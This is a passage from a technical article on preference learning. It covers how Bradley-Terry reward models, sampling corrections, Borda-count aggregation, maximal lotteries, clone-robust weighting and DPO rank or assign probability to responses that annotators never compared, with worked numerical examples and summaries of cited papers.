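A Gaussian prior also centers rewards on 0, in a bell curve with variance v. This amounts to subtracting a ridge penalty, r²/(2v), from the log-likelihood, where r is the response's reward. With no comparisons, only the penalty remains, and it is smallest at r = 0, so the fitted reward is 0. The two priors differ in how far a response's fitted reward falls as it loses comparisons. The table gives the fitted reward of a response that has lost every comparison, assuming its opponents' rewards are fixed at 0.

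| Losses | No prior | Half a win and half a loss against the ghost | Gaussian prior, variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any value | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −∞ | −1.10 | −0.40 |
| 5 | −∞ | −2.40 | −1.18 |
| 100 | −∞ | −5.30 | −3.36 |

The values in the ghost column equal −ln(2n + 1) after n losses. A Gaussian prior with a larger variance would allow lower rewards, so the statistician also has to choose the variance.

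Finite estimates can still be very uncertain. Turner and colleagues fitted their model to the 2002 NASCAR season, in which four of the 87 drivers finished last in every race they entered. An earlier analysis had dropped these four. With the ghost item, the model gives them log weights between −1.6 and −2.2 relative to a reference driver, but the standard errors are 1.8 to 1.9. We can't tell from these estimates whether the four drivers are much worse than the reference driver or about as good.

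These priors put the unknown item in the middle because they treat wins and losses symmetrically. Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, judges priors by what would be fair in a sports league. The prior should be the same for all teams, stay the same if we swap wins and losses, be a proper probability distribution, and not change for the remaining teams when we remove one. A Gaussian prior on the log weights meets all four requirements, and so does a family of logistic priors. Newman favors a logistic prior, reasoning that an unknown player's chance of beating an average one is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. That prior is equivalent to one full win and one full loss against the ghost.

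Any prior that is the same for every item and symmetric between winning and losing will put an uncompared item at the prior's center. This is reasonable for sports teams, and for a response that the policy produced and the developer discarded at random, because that response came from the same source as the ones annotators saw. It makes much less sense for an arbitrary text. A developer who expects arbitrary texts to be gibberish could center the prior for those texts at −10, which would rank them all last, and no comparison in the data would contradict that choice.

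Without the symmetry, an uncompared response can rank somewhere else. Maystre and Grossglauser use a Gamma prior, a skewed distribution over positive numbers, and prove that the estimate is always unique and finite if the prior's shape parameter is above 1. Adding up the fitting equations shows that an uncompared response then gets the average weight of the compared ones. A few strong responses can raise this average a lot. If the compared responses have weights of 8, 1, 0.6 and 0.4, the uncompared one gets 2.5 and ranks second out of five.

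### Reward models that score features

Developers rarely give each response its own weight. A reward model computes the reward from properties of the prompt and the response, so a comparison between two texts also changes the rewards of other texts that share those properties. The simplest version is linear. Suppose the reward of an answer about the rug is

r = a × (number of useful steps) + b × (length in hundreds of words)

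and annotators have compared three answers. P has one step and 100 words, Q has two steps and 100 words, and R has two steps and 200 words. They choose Q over P 69% of the time, a reward difference of 0.8, and R over Q 62% of the time, a difference of 0.5. The fit is then a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, which gives P a reward of 1.3, Q 2.1 and R 2.6.

An unsampled answer S has three steps and 100 words. Its reward is 2.9, so the model predicts that annotators would choose it over R 57% of the time. This seems about right if they value a third step as much as they valued the second. Another unsampled answer, T, spends 900 words on a single step. Its reward is 0.8 + 4.5 = 5.3, so the model predicts that it would beat R 94% of the time. Actual annotators would probably find T tedious. If they liked it about as much as P, its true reward would be 1.3, and they would choose it over R only 21% of the time.

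The model extrapolated in a straight line both times. This worked for S because value stayed linear in the number of steps, but failed for T because value didn't stay linear in length. We can't determine which will happen from comparisons among answers of 100 and 200 words, because any curve with the right difference between those two lengths fits the data perfectly, including one that falls steeply after 300 words.

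The data may not even determine the coefficients. If annotators had compared only P and R and had chosen R 79% of the time, we would know only that a + b = 1.3. With a = 1.3 and b = 0, S gets 3.9 and T gets 1.3. With a = 0 and b = 1.3, S gets 1.3 and T gets 11.7. A Gaussian prior on the coefficients splits the 1.3 equally between them (ignoring the slight shrinkage it also causes), and T wins again, although nothing in the comparisons favors length over steps. If no compared pair differs in whether the answer rhymes, the likelihood doesn't depend on the coefficient for rhyme, and the prior sets it to zero. A rhyming answer then gets the same reward as a prose answer with the same length and number of steps.

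Using features also changes the conditions under which the estimates are finite. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* relates the Zermelo-Ford condition to a known problem in logistic regression called separation. If some combination of features correctly predicts the winner of every comparison, making its coefficients larger always improves the fit, so the coefficients grow without limit. Finite estimates require overlap, meaning that every combination of features gets at least one comparison wrong. A response with no comparisons can therefore have a finite reward if there is overlap. A large neural network often has enough parameters to fit every training comparison, so the size of its rewards depends partly on penalties and on when the developer stops training.

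A neural network learns an internal representation of the text during training instead of using a hand-written list of features. Two responses get similar rewards if their representations are close in the directions that affect the reward. A warning about wool that nobody compared may score well because the network represents it much like other warnings that won, or badly because it starts like an answer that lost. Learned features also link prompts, since an advantage learned from one prompt carries over to others. They still don't give rewards a common zero across prompts, because anything that depends only on the prompt cancels when the model compares two responses to that prompt.

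### Responses from a different policy

These extrapolations matter most after further training, when the policy starts producing responses that were rare in the preference data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a reward-model generalization gap as the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on responses like those it was trained on and how well it does so on the optimised policy's responses. The harder the developer optimises, the more the policy may produce styles, lengths and formats that annotators rarely saw.

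Developers commonly train the policy to earn a high reward while penalising it for departing from the reference policy. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the ideal result multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. An error in the reward therefore has an exponential effect on a response's probability. The linear model overstated the reward of the 900-word answer T by 4, which makes T about 55 times too probable relative to a response with the correct reward when β = 1, and about 3,000 times too probable when β = 0.5. A reward model can cause this even if it predicts nearly all held-out comparisons correctly, because held-out comparisons from the old policy almost never include anything like T.

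*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the starting policy's responses gives inconsistent estimates for the updated policy, meaning they don't converge to the right values even with unlimited data. The linear example suggests that this happens because a straight line can't match a preference for length that rises and then falls, so the best line depends on which lengths are common. It slopes upward when fitted to short answers and would slope downward if fitted to long ones.

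The paper's method retrains the reward model as the policy changes and gives more weight to old comparisons whose responses the new policy is more likely to produce. A response that has become 100 times as probable gets 100 times the weight. On summarisation and chatbot tasks, the method significantly outperformed the baselines, even when the reward model was retrained only after every few policy updates. This is good evidence that mismatched data harm training, though a better final policy is only indirect evidence about the reward of any particular unfamiliar response. The method also needs the starting policy's probability for every response in the training data, and it has no comparisons to reweight if no annotator ever saw an answer like T.

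### Estimating from a sample of the options

Annotators see only a tiny sample of the possible responses, and this sampling could bias the weights. Daniel McFadden addressed a related problem in 1978 when modelling how households choose where to live. A household may choose from thousands of homes, too many to include in the calculation. McFadden showed that an analyst can keep the chosen home, add a sample of the others, and fit the model as if the household had chosen from only these homes, provided the calculation corrects for how they were selected.

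Let q(D given i) be the probability that the analyst ends up with short list D when the household chose home i. Among all the records with list D, the share in which i was the choice is

w(i) × q(D given i) / (sum of w(k) × q(D given k) over every k in D)

The weights of the homes outside D drop out because, in Luce's formula, the probability of each choice from the full set has the same sum in its denominator, and that sum cancels when we compare options within D. This cancellation requires IIA. If some homes were near-copies that competed mainly with each other, the odds within D would depend on what else was available, and the sum would not cancel.

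The correction matters when the sampling favors some options. Suppose again that responses A, B and C have weights 6, 3 and 1, and that people choose from all three. The analyst keeps each choice and adds one of the other two, with A and B each given nine times the sampling weight of C. People choose A 60% of the time, and the analyst then adds C in one case out of ten, so 6% of all records pair a chosen A with C. People choose C 10% of the time, and the analyst then adds A in half the cases, so 5% of all records pair a chosen C with A. Among records that contain A and C, the odds of A over C are therefore 6 to 5 instead of 6 to 1. Since q is 0.1 for A and 0.5 for C, dividing the odds by 0.1/0.5 restores 6 to 1. If the analyst drew the extra option with equal probabilities, q would be the same for both and no correction would be needed.

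In ordinary preference data, the menu is set before the annotator chooses from it. The probability of having that menu is therefore the same whichever response the annotator picks, so the factor q cancels, however often the sampling policy produces each response. The calculation can ignore how the menu was sampled as long as the annotator saw only the menu and the model of choice is right.

The problem comes back if a developer discards options after the choice. Suppose an annotator picks the best of A, B and C, and the developer keeps only the winner and the loser that an existing reward model scores lowest. The reward model ranks A first, B second and C third. If A wins, the developer saves it with C, but if C wins, the developer saves it with B. C can then never beat A in the saved data, so its estimated odds against A are zero, although it would win one in seven comparisons with A. McFadden's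 correction can't fix this, because it requires every option on the short list to have had some chance of being the recorded choice. Discarding one of the two losers at random would have avoided the problem.

McFadden's result justifies estimating weights from small menus, but it doesn't supply the weight of an option that appears on none of them. In his housing model, a home that never appeared on a short list got its weight from its price, location and other measured features. A response that nobody compared likewise gets its reward from its features, and that reward is only as accurate as the model's estimate of how those features affect choice outside the data.

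## Does leaving a response out change the ranking of the others?

If Luce's axiom holds for the annotators, leaving a response out doesn't change the ranking of the others, because the odds between them stay the same. With few comparisons, the estimates can still shift a little, because results against the missing response are indirect evidence about the others. But developers fit Bradley-Terry models to the choices of many different people, and if these people disagree in certain ways, leaving one response out can reverse the order of two others.

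### A reversal

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three responses, the colors blue (B), red (R) and green (G). In it, 60% of annotators rank B over R over G, and 40% rank R over G over B. If the policy produces only B and R, B wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher reward.

Now suppose the policy also produces G, and annotators compare all three pairs equally often. R beats G every time, because both groups prefer it, and beats B 40% of the time, so it wins 70% of its comparisons. B wins 60% against each opponent, and G wins 20% overall. The best-fitting weights are about 4.7 for R, 3.5 for B and 1 for G, so R ranks first.

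| Pair | Annotators' actual choices | Model fitted to B and R only | Model fitted to all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over R | 60% | 60% | 42% |
| R over G | 100% | no prediction | 82% |
| B over G | 60% | no prediction | 78% |

No annotator has changed their mind about B and R. Nobody ranks G first, so B would still get 60% of the votes if annotators picked a favorite from all three. Each annotator is consistent, but their pooled choices break the product rule. B beats R at odds of 1.5 to 1 and R always beats G, so under that rule B should always beat G. Instead, B loses to G 40% of the time. No set of weights fits all three pairs, and the best-fitting weights wrongly rank R above B.

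### Why the order follows average win rates

At the best fit, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, as with the ghost item. When annotators compare all pairs equally often, every response faces the same opponents, so a response with a higher reward has a higher predicted average win rate. The rewards therefore rank the responses in the same order as their actual average win rates.

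Voting theorists call this average the Borda count. In its usual form, each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate the voter ranks below it. With five voters split three to two as above, R gets 7 points, B gets 6 and G gets 2.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying equation back to Zermelo and prove a version for unequal sampling. If the policy draws the two responses on each menu independently, the rewards follow each response's chance of beating a random draw from that same policy, with identical responses counting as a tie. In the example, let g be the share of samples that are G. R's chance minus B's chance then works out as

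0.5g − 0.1

so R comes first only if G makes up more than 20% of the samples, however the rest divides between B and R. If G makes up 10%, B comes first. A rarely sampled response thus has little influence on the order of the others, while a common one can have a lot. If Luce's model were right, sampling frequency would affect only how much evidence there is.

The ranking also depends on which pairs annotators see. Suppose they compare B with R and B with G equally often, but never R with G. Weights of 1.5 for B and 1 each for R and G fit these data perfectly, so B ranks first even though half of the comparisons include G.

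Some developers show each pair to several annotators and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that the fitted model then ranks responses by the number of pairs in which they have a majority, which is known as the Copeland rule. B has a majority against both R and G, so it comes first again, but this method discards the size of each majority.

### Hidden differences between annotators

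Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they followed. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to evenly sampled pairs combines these differences by Borda count.

Their example is a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth −1 to 80% of users, who find it a slight nuisance, and +10 to the other 20%. Its average value is +1.2, but a response that includes it loses 80% of its comparisons with an otherwise identical response, so the reward model ranks the response that includes it lower.

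*AnyRank* (2026) gives a similar case that involves no people. The items being ranked are decision-making policies, and the higher score wins each comparison. One policy scores 1 in 70% of trials and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.7. Another scores 0.8 or 0.9 with equal probability, for an average of 0.85. The first policy wins 70% of their comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry ranking places it first however many trials there are. Each comparison records only which policy won, so a narrow win counts as much as a wide loss.

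Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if hidden differences act like independent noise with the same distribution for every response, the fitted order matches the order of average utility, except for some unusual distributions. But they also prove that no method can always recover the order of average utility from comparisons alone.

The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. In the reversal above, suppose the 60% who favor B pretend to prefer G, the response they like least, to R. R then beats G only 40% of the time, so R's average falls from 70% to 40%, G's rises to 50%, and B comes first with 60%.

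Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which half the comparisons record which response was more helpful and the other half record which was less harmful. They tested the models on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful response above the safe one 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25% for the model trained on both. Adding harmlessness labels would probably lower the 52% figure under any sensible way of combining the two kinds of label, so the drop to 25% isn't specific evidence for the Borda count. A small synthetic experiment gives more direct evidence, because the learned rewards closely followed the Borda count and departed from average utility.

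One remedy was to train a reward model that estimates a range of utilities for each response, then rank responses by the low end of that range. In the better of two versions, the harmful response ranked higher 13% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

### Two conditions called IIA

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual name for fitting a reward model to preference data and then training a policy to earn high rewards. Some papers claim that RLHF satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and others claim that it violates IIA. Maura-Rivero and colleagues explain that the two claims concern different conditions.

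In Luce's axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) concerns the odds within a choice model. With fitted weights of 4.7 for R, 3.5 for B and 1 for G, the model's odds of choosing R over B are about 1.4 to 1 on every menu that contains both, with or without G. Every Bradley-Terry model satisfies this condition because of its formula, even when it fits the annotators' choices badly.

In the voting sense, IIA requires a group's order of B and R to depend only on how each person orders B and R. Refitting the model without G lowers the odds of R against B from 1.4:1 to 2:3, which moves B above R. The rule that turns annotators' choices into a ranking therefore violates this condition, even though each of the two fitted models satisfies Luce's condition.

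Switching to another ranking rule can't fully solve this. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy IIA in the voting sense, respect unanimous preferences and avoid making one person a dictator. One way around this is to produce a lottery instead of a ranking.

### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses that has an expected margin of at least zero against any response or any other distribution. The margin of one response over another is the share of annotators who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second. In the example, B has a margin of +0.2 over both R and G, and R has a margin of +1 over G. Giving all the probability to B is therefore a maximal lottery, whether or not G is included.

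Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this by asking copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name their favorite color. They drew 2,048 comparisons from simulated voters with the rankings above and trained one copy by standard RLHF and another by a self-play method that approximates a maximal lottery. With only red and blue available, both copies almost always answered blue. When the data also included green, the RLHF copy almost always answered red, while the self-play copy still answered blue. In a third test, the voters' preferences formed a cycle. The RLHF copy settled on green, while the self-play copy gave each color about a third of the time.

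The results match the theory, but the task had only three possible answers and no penalty for departing from the reference policy. The self-play method also needed a rule for unsampled responses. The experimenters treated a sampled response as preferred to an unsampled one with certainty, and two unsampled responses as tied, so they decided in advance that every unsampled response ranks below every sampled one.

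A maximal lottery gives all the probability to a response that wins a majority against each of the others, if there is one, and otherwise mixes several responses. Exact copies of a response don't affect the result. Maximal lotteries also limit how much average utility the group can lose. Halpern and colleagues consider annotators who follow Bradley-Terry with rewards between 0 and 1, multiplied by a factor η that sets how sharply they distinguish responses. For large η, the best response has at most about η/2 times the average utility of the maximal lottery, and no rule has a better worst-case bound if each annotator supplies one comparison. For the response that Bradley-Terry ranks first, the worst-case ratio is at least about η and could be as high as the order of η².

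If 51% of annotators prefer B to every alternative, the lottery gives B all the probability, and the responses the other 49% prefer get none. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that the lottery mixes responses only when no response beats all the others by majority. They argue that mixing will be the norm, because under random rankings the chance that one response beats all the others goes to zero as responses are added. With three annotators, this chance shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses. However, their proof assumes that the weights of all responses stay within fixed bounds, which seems doubtful when the set includes both good answers and gibberish.

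Liu and colleagues also show that a reward model can represent the majority's choice in every pair only if there are no majority cycles, and that under the same assumptions a cycle becomes almost certain as responses are added. But a cycle among poor answers would hardly affect a policy that produces good ones.

Leaving a response out can also change the probabilities in a maximal lottery. In the earlier cycle, where 70% of annotators prefer the short answer to the well-sourced one, 70% prefer the well-sourced one to the friendly one, and 70% prefer the friendly one to the short one, the maximal lottery gives each answer a third. Without the friendly answer, the short one gets all the probability. Maximal lotteries satisfy a probabilistic version of IIA in the voting sense, but that version concerns how the group compares two given lotteries and doesn't keep each answer's share fixed.

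### What the model recovers when no weights fit

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) examines what fitting Bradley-Terry achieves when the model is wrong. It shows that the training loss equals a constant plus a weighted average, over all compared pairs, of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the actual win rate and the model's prediction. This divergence is zero for a perfect prediction and grows as the prediction gets worse. Each pair's weight is how often it appears in the data.

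With unlimited data, training therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the annotators' win rates on the pairs they saw. If some set of weights fits all of those win rates exactly, training recovers the win rates however unevenly the pairs were sampled. If none does, changing the sampling changes how much each error counts, and thus which model is closest.

Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way to produce data that Bradley-Terry always fits. If a developer draws the winning response from one source and the losing response independently from another, each response's weight is its probability under the first source divided by its probability under the second. Suppose a strong model gives answer A 30% of the time and a weak one gives it 10% of the time, so A's weight is 3. If the strong model gives answer B 5% of the time and the weak one 10%, B's weight is 0.5, and the odds that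 A beats B are 6 to 1. These weights measure how typical each answer is of the strong model compared with the weak one, which may differ from what people prefer. Bradley-Terry may not fit if the developer instead creates each winner by editing the loser, because the two are then not independent.

The paper tested its account on synthetic data with 16 items, using two sets of win rates with the same closest Bradley-Terry model. One set followed that model exactly and the other didn't. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to about 131,000, the fitted rewards approached that model's rewards in both cases. The average error in the predicted win rates fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the win rates followed the model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 when they didn't. In the second case, some error would remain however much data was added, because even the closest model doesn't match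 the true win rates.

A reward model that computes rewards from features may be unable to fit the preferences even when all annotators agree. Suppose the reward is a single coefficient times the length of the answer in hundreds of words. All annotators prefer a 200-word answer to a 100-word one, and prefer both to a 900-word one. Fitted to all three pairs equally, the coefficient is about −0.42, because the two comparisons with the 900-word answer involve much larger differences in length. The model then ranks the 100-word answer above the 200-word one, despite the unanimous preference for the 200-word answer. Without the 900-word answer, the coefficient is positive and the order is right. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that such failures can occur with linear rewards for a wide class of loss functions, including the Bradley-Terry loss. They can't occur when each response has its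 own free weight, because a response that everyone prefers to another has a higher Borda count.

### Near-copies

The Borda count compares each response with all the others, so the number of times the same answer appears also matters. In the same cycle, Bradley-Terry gives all three answers the same reward. If we add a reworded friendly answer that annotators treat just like the original, the well-sourced answer has two opponents that it beats 70% of the time instead of one, and its average win rate rises from 50% to 57%. The short answer's falls to 43%. The fitted model then predicts that the well-sourced answer beats the short one 60% of the time, although 70% of annotators prefer the short one.

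Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define what it would take to avoid this. They describe each response by a list of numbers, such as an embedding that a language model computes from the text, and treat two responses as approximate clones if their lists are very close. A method is robust to approximate clones if, for any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding a new response within ε of an existing one has only small effects:

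- The rewards of the new response and its neighbor differ by at most δ.
- The rewards of all the earlier responses change by at most δ.

The definition assumes that the data give the true win rate for every pair, so it sets aside sampling error.

Regularised maximum likelihood, the standard method with a ridge penalty, fails this test. In the example, the gap that opens between the short and well-sourced answers is just as large even if the reworded answer differs from the original by only a comma. The penalty reduces the gap but doesn't remove it.

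The paper's repair gives each response a uniqueness weight, separate from its Luce weight, equal to the fraction of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' uniqueness weights. If the two friendly answers split the weight of the original and the others keep theirs, all the rewards are equal again. In a two-dimensional illustration, three responses at corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth very near the third changes the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24, and the third and fourth responses share a total of 0.42. These changes vanish as the fourth response moves closer to the third.

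The fitted order now follows a weighted average win rate, in which each sampled response represents all the unsampled responses that are closer to it than to any other sampled response. Procaccia and colleagues show that the resulting fit approximates the one from comparisons of responses spread evenly over the whole space.

Procaccia and colleagues tried the weighted method on a single prompt, "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the standard method, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward in the original data, but descriptions about art overtook them once the data included extra near-copies. Under the weighted method, the averages barely changed. The researchers built the example to show the problem and say that it isn't evidence of how common such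 cases are in practice.

The repair requires an embedding, a measure of distance and a boundary for the space of possible responses. It also requires each annotator's rewards to change only gradually with distance. An embedding may put two similarly worded refusals close together even though some annotators don't treat them as interchangeable. The boundary also matters because a strange response in an otherwise empty region gets a large weight, even if nobody would want a response from that region.

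Robustness to clones doesn't guarantee IIA in the voting sense either. If the responses are evenly spread, the weighted method is the same as the standard one, so R still overtakes B when G is added to the data. Even if the embedding places R and G side by side and they split half of the total weight, G's share is 25%, which is above the 20% threshold, so R still comes first.

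## Where does probability go when a model is trained directly on preference pairs?

Many developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on preference pairs, most often with direct preference optimization (DPO). The language model then ranks responses through its own probabilities, which must add up to 1 over all possible texts. If training takes probability away from the responses in the data, unsampled responses gain it, whether or not they are good.

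### From a penalised reward to a loss on pairs

Rafailov and colleagues, who proposed DPO in 2023, started from the ideal policy under a penalty for departing from the reference policy, the same formula that made the 900-word answer T too probable:

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π(y) is the policy's probability of response y, π_ref(y) is the reference policy's, and Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

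r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

So any policy implies a reward for every response. Apart from a constant, it is β times the logarithm of how much more probable the response has become since the start of training. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, and the constant β ln Z cancels from that difference. If annotators chose response w over response l, the DPO loss for the pair is

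−ln σ( β ln(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β ln(π(l)/π_ref(l)) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns a lead in reward into a win probability. The cancellation is what makes the method practical, because calculating Z would mean adding up a term for every possible text. It also means that the loss depends only on the two responses in the pair.

### Many policies with the same loss

Suppose the reference policy gives response A a probability of 0.4, B 0.4 and C 0.2. Annotators choose A over B 80% of the time and never see C. With β = 1, the loss is lowest when the policy makes A four times as probable as B. All four policies in the table do this, so they fit the data equally well.

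| Policy | A | B | C | Implied reward of A | of B | of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing on C | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 | −∞ |
| Nearly everything on C | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.95 | −2.30 | −3.69 | 1.56 |
| Gradient descent on separate scores | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.51 | −0.88 | −0.18 |
| Closest to the reference | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.43 | −0.96 | 0.15 |

C can have any probability as long as A and B split the rest four to one. Ranked by implied reward, C is last if its probability is below 1/11, first if it is above 2/7, and between A and B otherwise. The data also don't determine C's rank in a reward model with one free weight per response, but there a prior does.

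Implied rewards can also be misleading for very rare texts. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of these methods (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), notes that the implied reward is undefined where the reference probability is zero and poorly calibrated where it is small. A text whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion gets an implied reward of 6.9, while A could get at most 0.92, even with a probability of 1. The text would rank far above A even though the model would almost never produce it.

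### Where training actually ends up

Training starts from the reference policy and moves in small steps, which affects which of the fitting policies it reaches. Suppose each response has its own score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Every comparison of A and B raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the same amount, while C's score doesn't change. Training stops when A's score has risen by ln 2 and B's has fallen by ln 2, which gives the third policy in the table. C's implied reward is then halfway between A's and B's, where a symmetric prior would have put it. This kind of training never reaches the policy with 95% on C, even though that policy fits equally well.

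C's probability still fell, from 0.20 to 0.17, because A gained more probability than B lost. If the reference policy had instead given A 0.1, B 0.7 and C 0.2, the same changes in score would have raised C to 0.27, because B would have lost more probability than A gained.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that the probability of a response outside the data doesn't change. The proof updates each response's log ratio separately and leaves out the rescaling, so C's score stays constant but its probability can change. The paper is still right to conclude that, without shared parameters, DPO has no signal that would favor a good response missing from the data. It also shows that if the chosen and rejected responses come from two independent sources, DPO multiplies each response's reference probability by the ratio of its frequency in the chosen source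 to its frequency in the rejected source, raised to the power 1/β. This ratio is the response's Bradley-Terry weight, as Pukdee and colleagues found, and it is undefined (0/0) for a response that neither source produces.

In a real network, changing the probability of one response also changes the scores of others. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows, for a small, 410-million-parameter model, that the chosen and rejected responses can both lose probability while the gap between them widens. Researchers call a drop in the chosen response's probability likelihood displacement, and it is a particular worry for refusals. The lost probability moves to outputs that already had high probability. A theorem in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) similarly describes probability moving to other responses that were likely at the start. This suggests that the responses that gain probability are mostly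 fluent texts the reference policy could easily have produced, rather than gibberish.

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) also points out that pushing the rejected response's probability towards zero is enough to minimize the loss for that pair, whatever happens to the chosen response. If the two responses lose probability in total, responses outside the data must gain it.

### Coverage

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) asked how well the data must cover the possible responses before DPO can guarantee a good policy. In their counterexample, the reference policy produces only two of three responses, and DPO's implied rewards for those two are nearly right but slightly too low. If both rewards are too low by 0.1 and β is 0.1 (Pan and colleagues describe values from 0.03 to 0.1 as common), each of the two responses gets only exp(−1), or 37%, of its ideal probability.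 The remaining 63% of the total probability goes to the third response. Because the two errors are equal, the predicted choice between the first two responses is still exactly right.

The penalty for departing from the reference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's own responses. It is infinite in the counterexample because the policy gives some probability to the third response, which the reference policy never produces. The policy therefore does infinitely badly on the objective that DPO was derived from.

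Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage, which means that no policy training might produce can make any response more than C times as probable as the reference model does. The trained policy's shortfall from the ideal policy is then at most proportional to C times the root-mean-square error of the implied rewards. A language model that samples from the full softmax always meets this condition for some C, but for a typical long response C may have to be about 10^30, which makes the guarantee useless.

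The paper's result for reinforcement learning with a separate reward model requires less coverage. The paper calls this method "online" because the policy generates new responses during training and the reward model scores them, without any new human judgements. If the absolute value of the reward model's output never exceeds some bound R', coverage only has to hold for policies within a limited divergence from the reference. The trained policy's divergence is then at most 2R'/β.

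This limit can be loose. With R' = 1 and β = 0.1 it is 20, which would allow a policy to put 10% of its probability on a response that is roughly e^200 times less probable under the reference. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded divergence can still allow enormous ratios, so they assume that the ratios stay reasonable. They also concede that the same counterexample would apply to the reward-model approach if the reward for the third response could be unlimited. That approach uses no more information about the third response than DPO does. Its advantage comes from capping rewards, which developers routinely do, and from measuring the penalty on responses that the policy produces.

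### Penalties that reach unsampled responses

Song and colleagues turned this into a method called HyPO, which adds a divergence penalty to the DPO loss and measures it on fresh, unlabeled samples from the policy. In the example with A, B and C, even a tiny penalty favors the policy with the lowest divergence among those that fit equally well. That is the last policy in the table, with a divergence of 0.15, compared with 1.35 for the policy with 95% on C. Its implied reward for C is the average of A's and B's, weighted by their probabilities, so C again ranks between them even though no annotator placed it there.

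When models summarised Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, HyPO had a higher win rate than DPO but a lower one than full reinforcement learning. Compared with DPO, it raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% for a model with 1.4 billion parameters and from 44.4% to 50.5% for one with 2.8 billion. It also reduced divergence from the reference, from 44.9 to 27.1 for the smaller model and from 69.0 to 49.0 for the larger. When Song and colleagues trained only the last four layers of Llama 3 8B, DPO lowered the score on the chat benchmark MT-Bench from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it at 8.09. The experiments show that the penalty keeps the policy closer to its starting point without hurting quality, but they don't show which responses had been gaining the probability.

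DPO-Positive penalises any drop in the chosen response's probability below its reference value. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes choosing this method for a Polish language model after trying several, and describes such drops as most likely when the two responses in a pair differ very little. In the example, the penalty rules out the policy that gives A only 0.04. But it allows one with 0.4 on A, 0.1 on B and 0.5 on C, where the unsampled response C ranks first with an implied reward of 0.92, compared with 0 for A.

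### Does training even order the sampled responses?

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured ranking accuracy, which is how often a trained model gives the chosen response in a pair a higher probability than the rejected one. This differs from the accuracy of the implied rewards, which compares how much each response's probability has changed since the start of training. Most of the models they tested had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common preference datasets.

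On one dataset with several judgements per pair, four chat models with about 7 billion parameters each (Zephyr, Tulu 2, Gemma and Llama 2) scored 40% to 42%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Length partly explains the low scores, since annotators tend to prefer longer answers and longer texts have lower probabilities. With an adjustment for length, the models scored 53% or 54%. Chen and colleagues also calculated the scores that perfect training would achieve across a range of β values. The median was between 93% and 99% without the adjustment, and between 73% and 98% with it.

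If a share α of annotators prefer response w to response l, perfect training multiplies the reference policy's odds of w against l by (α/(1 − α))^(1/β). For example, if the reference makes l a thousand times as probable as w and 80% of annotators prefer w, then with β = 0.1 the factor is 4^10, or about a million, and w ends up about a thousand times as probable as l. With β = 1 the factor is only 4, and l is still 250 times as probable as w.

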